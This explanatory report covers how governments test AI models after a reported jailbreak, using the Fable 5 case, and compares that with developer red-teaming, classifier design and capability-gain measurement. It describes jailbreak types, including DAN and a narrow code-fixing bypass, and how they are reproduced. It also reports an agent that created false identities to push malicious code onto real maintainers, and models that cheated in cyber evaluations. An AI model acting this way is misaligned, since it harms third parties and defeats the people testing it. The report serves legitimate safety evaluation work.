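# Government tests of AI models after a reported vulnerability, and how they differ from developer red-teaming

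## Model safeguards, jailbreaks and the bodies that test them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build safeguards into their AI models to stop them from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Occasionally someone finds a way around these safeguards and reports it. Someone must then judge whether the flaw is real and how much it matters. The developer knows the model best, but it also has an interest in keeping the product on sale, so a government may decide to test the model itself. A government test prompted by a reported flaw is a post-disclosure test.

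In June 2026, US officials learned of a reported way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. The Commerce Department restricted access to it, and Anthropic took it offline until 1 July. Two weeks after the restriction, the seriousness of the flaw was still in dispute, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper argued that the government lacked a settled process for judging such reports. What that process would have to examine depends on how safeguards work and fail.

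### Safeguards in layers

A public model usually has several safeguards. Developers build one into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests, such as how to make a bomb. This training affects what the model will answer more than what it can answer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which the company gave only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

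Refusals are also uneven. Scale AI, which builds tests of AI models, worked with the US government on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and tested roughly 30 leading models on them. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had possible harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

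Developers also use classifiers, which are separate, smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and block those they score as harmful. When a classifier flags something on Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a weaker Anthropic model answers instead. Anyone seeking forbidden help therefore has to get past more than one system. As the remaining layer, developers review past activity for patterns of misuse, which can reveal a purpose that no single request shows. Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth" and concedes that no layer is perfect alone.

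Classifiers learn from examples, and much of their error comes from those examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company retrained the model's biology classifier. The company first wrote rules about what to block and allow, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. No set of rules and examples covers every case, and in some fields legitimate and harmful work look alike. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. If someone asks about that venom, a classifier may block a pharmacologist (a false positive) or let a poisoner through (a false negative).

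When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce far more false positives than correct flags. Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

A developer can choose whether its safeguards err more towards blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, which reduces the chance of missing a harmful one. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch the safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* gives Anthropic's figure for all subjects, which is that the safeguards were triggered in under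 5% of sessions on average.

In June Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported Fable 5 technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. In August it narrowed the biology classifier, and in its tests the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The company said it had verified that the narrower version would still "generally" trigger on dangerous material, but it gave no figure for how much the classifier now misses. A government tester would want that figure too, since a classifier can reduce one kind of error simply by making more of the other.

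### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. It is universal if it works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and narrow if it works for only one or a few kinds. The classic universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a passage of text from the early days of ChatGPT. According to CNAS, users could add it to almost any forbidden question and get an answer.

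The Fable 5 affair may include a mild example of a narrow jailbreak. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris said that the model had declined to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but had complied with a request to fix it. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended, so it is debatable whether this was a jailbreak at all.

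Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it reaches only into the safety margin, where the blocked requests were probably harmless anyway. It put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in that class. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it used its own scale because the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It published a proposal for a common framework, which it wrote would let developers and governments discuss the risks in consistent terms.

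The severity of a jailbreak depends only partly on its breadth. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do little with them. That is reasonable for most forbidden requests, but much less so if the jailbreak unlocks a step towards a weapon. A universal jailbreak may also yield little that a search engine would not. Hayum's analysis for CNAS therefore scores how widely a jailbreak works separately from how dangerous the unlocked material is. A tester also has to measure the capability gain, which is what the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what freely available tools allow.

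Knowing that a model can be jailbroken reveals little about it, because testers keep finding jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that every system the institute tested remained open to some form of bypass, although its attackers now needed far longer to find a universal jailbreak than the few minutes it had once taken them. A reported jailbreak will therefore often be real, and most of the argument is about how much it matters.

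### Two neighbouring problems

The word "vulnerability" can be confusing here because it also means an exploitable software bug, such as a login page that lets a visitor in when the password field is empty. A programmer can correct the faulty line, and anyone can then submit an empty password to confirm the fix. A jailbreak has no faulty line to correct, because the model and its classifiers have learned an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse. CNAS explains that better training data can sharpen this boundary but never make it exact. Retraining also shifts the boundary for requests other than the reported one, which is why Anthropic's June repair came with a success rate and additional false positives. A tester who checks such a repair has to try variants of the technique many times.

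Companies also have a long-standing routine for receiving reports of software bugs, and jailbreaks mostly fall outside it. Most AI developers exclude them from their disclosure programmes entirely, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic opened a channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 only after the withdrawal. (In that affair both senses of the word were in play at once: the reported flaw lay in the model's safeguards, and what it let the researchers obtain was a list of vulnerabilities in other software.)

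An agent that acts outside its instructions poses a different problem from a jailbreak. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 the UK institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Blocking a particular kind of prompt would not have helped, because nobody had prompted the agent to deceive anyone. Nobody had tricked it past its classifiers either, because the testers had switched them off, as they commonly do to measure a model's full capabilities. The institute accepted that its set-up had partly enabled the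 behaviour, and it responded with tighter network controls and live monitoring of its tests.

### CAISI, UK AISI and the NSA

Three government bodies matter most for testing reported flaws. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

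The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications. The institute tests leading models before and after release and shares its findings with the companies, but it has no regulatory power (The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

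The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency under the Department of War, long known as the Department of Defense. In 2023 it announced an AI Security Center to develop evaluation methods and risk frameworks, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the agency to help build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and directed its director to decide which models are powerful enough for the order's special arrangements.

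The three bodies differ widely in resources and in how much they make public. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI gets $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and cited two unnamed former officials who said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. On 24 November, after that report, the centre published draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). UK AISI publishes more, but shares much of its work only with government agencies and companies. The NSA's measurements are classified by design. Outsiders therefore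 often learn of a government's finding from the company whose model it concerns.

### Three occasions for a test

Governments test models before release, routinely after release, and in response to reported flaws. Testing before release depends on the developer's cooperation, because the public cannot yet use the model. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five large American developers that allow testing before release and assessments afterward. The testers ask broadly what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

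Routine tests of models already in use measure much the same things. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly measured the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, soon after its launch, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI has done the same with several other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a government can test them without the developer's cooperation.

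A post-disclosure test starts from a claim that a specific technique gets a specific model to do something forbidden. Testers have to reproduce the result, work out how widely the technique applies and what it adds to existing tools, and later check whether the fix works. They may have only days to do this, while the model is in use or its customers wait for it to be restored. These tests often draw on the people and tools that governments built up for testing before release. Anthropic says that in the Fable 5 case, researchers from CAISI, which had long tested the company's models before launch, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. CNAS proposes making this work permanent, with CAISI and the NSA jointly receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing them and trying them on other companies' models.

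## How government tests differ from a developer's own red-teaming

A test is government-run if a public body chooses the question, has its own staff or contractors run the test, and decides who sees the findings and what to do about them. If any of these conditions is missing, the government is relying at least partly on someone else's judgement. An agency that only reads a developer's test report has not run a test, though real cases are often less clear-cut.

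### Hard cases

Government testers often work closely with the developer's engineers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily contact with both agencies during critical phases of testing. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators before major releases. A joint test is still government-run as long as the agency's staff choose what to attack and carry out the attacks. But the developer can unintentionally influence what they test. Anthropic gave the testers its list of specific prohibited requests and the criteria by which it judges answers. This saves a lot of time, but testers who work from the list are checking whether the model breaks Anthropic's rules, and they may overlook a danger that the rules don't cover.

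It can also be unclear whose result a government test is. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the British announcement of this work, takes up only a few paragraphs and refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites for the rest, so the public read the developers' accounts of flaws that the agencies had found.

A company may also test a partner's model because officials asked it to. Amazon researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, and Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that it was unclear whether they had been acting on a White House request. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon itself confirmed only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Even if officials did ask, this was not a government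 test, because Amazon's own researchers ran it and Amazon held the findings until it passed them on. A contract that let officials set the question and keep the results would change the answer. (Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had commercial interests in the outcome, though it is hard to say which way they pointed.)

The last case that is hard to classify is an audit by a licensed auditor. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would require leading AI developers to have a licensed auditor and would put CAISI in charge of licensing. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If the developer hires and pays the auditor, the audit falls outside the definition of a government test because, as with a financial audit, the state decides who may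 do the work but does not do it.

A test can be government-run even if the developer pays for part of it. Anthropic has promised the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, so an agency could run its own test on computing power that the developer provides. The agency would then depend on the company for the means to carry out the test.

### How developers test their own models

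A developer's testing begins with its own staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Internal testers also build a library of past attacks, which engineers can run automatically against each new version of a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 exchanges from past attacks to compare designs for Anthropic's classifiers. Automated reruns are quick, but a classifier can get better at stopping old attacks without getting better at stopping new ones. The paper therefore concluded that people still had to attack the system regularly. It also found that ordinary software bugs in the surrounding system could let harmful requests through, however good the classifier was.

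Developers hire specialists for knowledge their staff lack. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes in-depth tests with outside experts on particular policy topics, and evaluations by independent organisations such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do. It lists UK AISI and CAISI alongside them. A developer may present a government's test as part of its own testing programme, which is another reason to ask who chose the question and who owns the result.

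Bug bounties bring in many more people by inviting outsiders to attack a system and paying those who succeed. In an early exercise for Anthropic's classifiers, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000, according to the company's account as quoted by Willison. Outsiders try things that would not occur to the staff, but they concentrate on the attacks that pay best. For its later bounties, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. That makes sense if universal jailbreaks are the main worry, but it gives participants less reason to look for narrow ones like the bypass that took Fable 5 offline.

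Testing cannot show that a model has no jailbreaks left, so the developer eventually has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer also has to consider how many harmless requests a safeguard refuses and how much computing power it uses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and increased computing use by nearly a quarter. A later design resisted attacks much better but used 50% more computing power than the system it replaced, so the researchers looked for a more efficient one.

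Testing continues after release. Since the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic has been setting up a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

### The January 2026 classifier study

The study by Cunningham and colleagues, all of them Anthropic staff, gives an unusually full account of a developer's red-teaming. They tested four versions of the classifiers that protect Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in a bounty programme tried to find a single strategy that would get the protected model to answer eight forbidden questions in detail. The top reward reached $35,000.

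The researchers first put the same questions to a model without safeguards and used its answers to write a checklist for each question. Other models then graded the participants' answers against the checklists. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. The researchers called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

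| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap first screen, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
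| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The last row shows Anthropic's headline result. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee, and found no universal jailbreak. They made nearly two attempts a minute, which suggests that they automated many of them.

They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. It must have worked on six or seven of the eight questions, since it beat the threshold of five but did not work on all of them. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field, and this attack seems to meet that definition. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is true only if "universal" means all eight questions.

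The vulnerability counts are also small. 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities at the last generation's rate, and just under two at the rate of the two middle versions. The actual count of one is a good result, but the improvement on the middle versions could easily be chance. The rows are not strictly comparable either, because the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards along the way, and the classifiers were protecting different Claude models.

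Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the third version and never got it to answer all eight questions. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production version faced only about a third as many attempts in the bounty, so its clean record there is weak evidence that experts could not break it. The researchers do not identify the experts, although they thank UK AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions. Anthropic left the experts' success out of its shorter public summary.

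The study also measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's ability. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks of a kind that had beaten the older classifiers. An attacker may therefore get a much worse answer than the model could normally give, so a tester who only counts refusals will overstate the danger. These results don't transfer directly to Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, because all eight forbidden questions were about weapons.

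### Purpose and knowledge

A developer tests mainly to improve its product and decide when to release it. Britain's AI Security Institute says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help companies strengthen their systems. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". After a report of a flaw, a government also has to decide whether to act, for instance by restricting the model or warning the people whose systems are exposed. Many of those people will never have used the model and have no commercial relationship with the developer.

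If an agency checks only whether a bypass still works, the developer's easiest response is to block more of everything, including harmless requests. Developers hear every day from the users whose requests are refused, so they have good reason to count these false positives.

A government agency isn't neutral either. NIST says that the American centre is also industry's main point of contact in the government, and that it works to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The centre has also moved closer to politics. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Staff this close to the White House may find it awkward to report that a flaw is minor if the president's advisers have already called it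 serious.

Governments know more than developers about some threats. Anthropic credits them with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how. Some of UK AISI's staff come from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director was a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. This knowledge matters most for estimating how much a model would add to an attacker's capabilities. A list of software flaws may be little help to a foreign intelligence service that already has better tools, but a great help to a criminal group that has everything else it needs. Officials may know which groups such a list would help, while a company usually has to guess.

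The difference is clearest for nuclear weapons, because much of what makes a question about them dangerous is secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the company's work on a classifier for such questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile.

Not every government tester has secret knowledge, though. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but it works with the intelligence agencies on methods. Developers also have their own knowledge of threats, because they can see how people try to misuse their models. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its reports on such misuse before publishing them.

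The developer's greatest advantage is its knowledge of the system. Its engineers know how they trained the model and can read its internal activity, as the production classifier does. They can also search past traffic for a reported technique and retrain the safeguard that failed. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. Developers can share much more with government testers than they offer the public. Anthropic found that the testers worked better when it did so, but developers choose what to share.

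People who built a system tend to share assumptions about where it is weak. Anthropic says that one government attack exposed an underlying weakness and led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. An agency that tests several companies' models can also take a technique that beat one developer's safeguards and try it on another's, whereas a developer can normally test only the versions of its rivals' models that are on sale.

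### Continuity, staff and publication

Developers can test their models every day, but governments can test only when they have access, which developers in both Britain and the United States grant under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which drew on the Financial Times' unnamed sources. The British government said that the institute continued to work closely with the company, but the institute lost its chance to find flaws before customers had the model. The loss may also affect later tests. Anthropic had written a year earlier that sustained collaboration lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find its more complex weaknesses.

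CAISI, the American centre, has had trouble keeping its leaders. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department that Collin Burns, an AI researcher formerly at Anthropic, lost the top job in April after four days, and that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new testing agreements, but the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about them in May without explanation, according to Transformer.

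Money and staff are a harder limit on government testing. A loan from a federal technology fund brings CAISI's budget this year to about $15 million. UK AISI still has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, by Transformer's count. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considers $15 million too little for the tasks the government has given CAISI. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the budget only to $20 million. Even UK AISI pays staff outside its senior leadership at most £145,000, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

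These agencies have small but very good staffs. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. A small expert team can find problems that a larger group misses, as happened in Anthropic's study, but it cannot test everything. Officials told WIRED in June 2026 that neither CAISI nor the NSA could pursue every jailbreak, and that developers should test continually.

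That view is hard to reconcile with the CNAS proposal to put the same two agencies in charge of reproducing reported jailbreaks. With their current staff, the agencies would have to focus on the serious cases. In practice, the developer would often decide which cases were serious before the government had tested anything.

Developers can publish or withhold most of what they find, but more senior officials often make that decision for government testers. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. Senator Budd, a Republican, cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, and asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST has nonetheless continued to publish the centre's guidance and its work on Chinese models. The restriction seems to affect mainly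 American models, which most need an outside check on the developer's account.

It also makes the centre's record hard to judge. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have found flaws that the companies did not or could not mention. The rules are also partly hidden. In September 2026 the administration reached an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for key documents about its voluntary testing framework, but in November it declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

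The government can keep its findings from the developer as well as the public. Under the executive order of 2 June, the director of the NSA decides when to share classified assessments of a model's cyber capabilities with its developer. A developer could therefore face a government decision based on test results it has never seen.

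## How a reported flaw is tested, step by step

The process that CNAS proposed in June 2026 and the methods that UK AISI has published since 2024 together point to five steps for testing a reported jailbreak:

1. Obtain a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the bypass.
2. Reproduce the bypass on the version of the model that the public uses, recording the settings and running many trials.
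3. Vary the task to see how widely the bypass works.
4. Run the same tasks on weaker public models and on a safeguards-off version.
5. Test again after the developer's fix, and count false positives.

The CNAS proposal covers receiving a report, reproducing the bypass, trying variants and judging whether the bypass unlocks anything new, but not retesting after a fix. UK AISI has described repeated trials, tests of breadth, comparisons between models and tests with safeguards off, but mostly as part of its routine work rather than in response to a reported flaw. CAISI did test the repaired safeguards of Fable 5, though the public account of this comes from Anthropic.

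### A report that others can repeat

Testing a reported jailbreak requires the exact prompts and the conversation around them, the model's answers, the date, the product and the settings. The report should also give the number of failed attempts, because a screenshot of one success doesn't show whether the prompt works every time or once in 200 tries.

In the Fable 5 affair, according to CNAS, Anthropic said that only "verbal evidence" supported the claim of a bypass, while the administration pointed to a "highly credible trusted partner". A credible source is a good reason to start testing at once. But if testers with only a verbal account can't repeat the bypass, they won't know whether the claim was wrong or they missed a detail.

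A report with enough detail to test a flaw also has enough detail for someone to misuse it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) printed shortened versions of the harmful answers they obtained and sent the full ones privately to the companies concerned. UK AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous test tasks. In *From bugs to bypasses*, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far the software industry's rules for reporting bugs could apply to AI safeguards. The CNAS proposal doesn't specify what a report must contain.

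### Reproducing the bypass

The testers should attack the version the public uses, including its classifiers and any checks on the user's account. A pre-release copy may lack some of these safeguards or have older versions. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. According to OpenAI, CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

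Testers have to record the settings because two users can get different answers to the same prompt. OpenAI says its Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A government tester who sends many forbidden requests might well be classed as higher risk, and would then fail to reproduce a bypass that works for other users.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single trial is weak evidence. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute normally ran every task ten times on each model. Ten trials will almost certainly reveal a bypass that works half the time, but they have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of missing one that works 10% of the time. The institute has since released a tool that keeps running trials only where the result is still uncertain.

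Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. They often leave this to another AI model, which can count too many successes or too few. *JailMeter* (2026), a study of these automated graders, found that a more capable grading model did not reliably grade better. Under some grading methods, it amplified an existing bias and inflated the number of successes, and under a stricter method it missed many real ones. Cybersecurity tasks can be checked more reliably because an attack either gets into the target or doesn't. But UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to review what the model did as well as its score.

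A successful reproduction proves that the bypass works on that version of the model, but the model's answers may still be useless. UK AISI notes that a model can comply with a harmful request and give information that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

### How widely the bypass works

Testers can change the task to see how much a bypass unlocks, and they can keep the task but reword the bypass to see whether the developer could stop it by blocking a particular phrase. They should choose their tasks in advance, because a narrow bypass will look broad if they only try requests that resemble the reported one.

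In its April 2026 test of GPT-5.5, UK AISI found an unusually broad jailbreak. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. This is strong evidence about the model's cybersecurity safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the jailbreak would work on requests about biological weapons, for which a developer may use a separate classifier.

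Most jailbreaks work on some tasks and fail on others, and testers disagree about how often one must work to count as universal. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields. Anthropic's January study required it to work on only a majority of the questions in a field. A jailbreak that works on 60% of cybersecurity requests would meet Anthropic's definition but not FAR.AI's, so testers should publish the percentage as well as the label.

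CNAS proposes that the government try a reported bypass on other companies' models. If a government restricts one model because of a bypass that works equally well on a rival's, people with bad intentions can switch to the rival. The results could differ widely between models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each of four leading models. Hundreds were universal on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were universal on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

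### What the bypass adds

To measure the capability gain, testers run the same tasks on several models. Here is an invented example, in which a tester has 40 hacking tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Reported model, safeguards working | 0 |
| Reported model with the bypass | 12 |
| Weaker model that anyone can download | 11, all among the same 12 |
| Reported model, safeguards off | 34 |

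The score of zero without the bypass is the control, and it confirms that the safeguards were running. The rise from 0 to 12 tasks is far too large to be chance, so the bypass must have caused it. But anyone with the downloadable model could already do 11 of those tasks, so the bypass adds only one task to what people could do before.

The stronger model may complete one task that the weaker model fails. If the tester ran each task only once, that difference could be luck, and the weaker model might succeed on a second try. If it keeps failing, what the task involves matters more than the number of tasks separating the two models. Taking over a company's whole network is a much larger gain than finding one more simple bug in a program.

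With its safeguards off, the model can do 34 of the tasks. The bypass unlocked 12 of them, so the safeguards still block the other 22. A bypass that unlocked all 34 would add 23 tasks to the 11 that the weaker model can do, assuming that the 34 include those 11. A government could reasonably decide that the reported flaw is minor and still want the developer to strengthen the safeguards before someone finds a worse flaw.

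Forty tasks is also a small sample. If the tester picked them at random from all the hacking tasks that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the bypass's success rate is 18% to 45%, using the Wilson method, as Timm and colleagues do. The zero result without the bypass is uncertain too. Even if the safeguards let through 7% of such tasks, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none get through in a sample of 40.

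How much a bypass appears to add can depend on which public model it is compared with, and the best public model changes every few months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the same cybersecurity tasks on open-weight and closed models. In 2026 it found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. A bypass that adds a lot in June may therefore add little by December. But AISI cautions that this result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Testers have to repeat the comparison each time rather than rely on a typical lag.

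The comparison is fair only if the testers try equally hard with each model. Much of an agent's performance depends on its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and organises its work. UK AISI raised a model's score on cybersecurity tasks by almost ten percentage points by improving only the scaffold. The improved scaffold also matched a basic one's performance while using about 13% of the computing budget. If testers carefully tune the bypassed model but run the public one with standard settings, they will exaggerate the capability gain. A developer that makes the comparison itself, as Anthropic did with weaker models in the Fable 5 case, has an incentive to understate it.

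Testers also have to measure the jailbroken model directly, because they can't safely assume how much a jailbreak weakens it. Anthropic's January study found large losses in performance for Claude Opus 4. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, later tested 28 jailbreaks on sets of science questions. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its score on average, but the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost less than 8%. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, the average loss was 40%, so exam-style results may not carry over to hacking.

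### Zero Energy: a test with the safeguards off

A safeguards-off test measures what a model can do but not how hard its safeguards are to get past. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a routine test of this kind, which was not prompted by a reported flaw. The institute had three OpenAI models attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network, without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak route planted by their designers, but this one did not.

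GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although UK AISI says more time or different prompting might have helped it (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

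UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and said that the results did not reflect performance with them on. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in mid-November, before the model's release. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help. In the invented example, a test like Zero Energy would supply only the figure of 34. It would not show whether the public version would immediately refuse a request to break into a network or whether a simple trick would get past its safeguards.

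Safeguards have to be tested separately. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On these figures, Astra, the newer model, is more dangerous without safeguards but harder to misuse with them. Capability and resistance to attack don't generally rise together, however. When UK AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

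The Zero Energy result also depends partly on an error in the router's settings, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. They should first have had to break into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but UK AISI compares their position to that of an intruder already inside the network. The test is therefore good evidence that the models could take over this network from inside, but weak evidence that they could break in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

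If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply with 95% confidence that the true success rate on the misconfigured network is at least 78%. More runs would measure that rate more precisely, but they would not show the success rate on a correctly configured network. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

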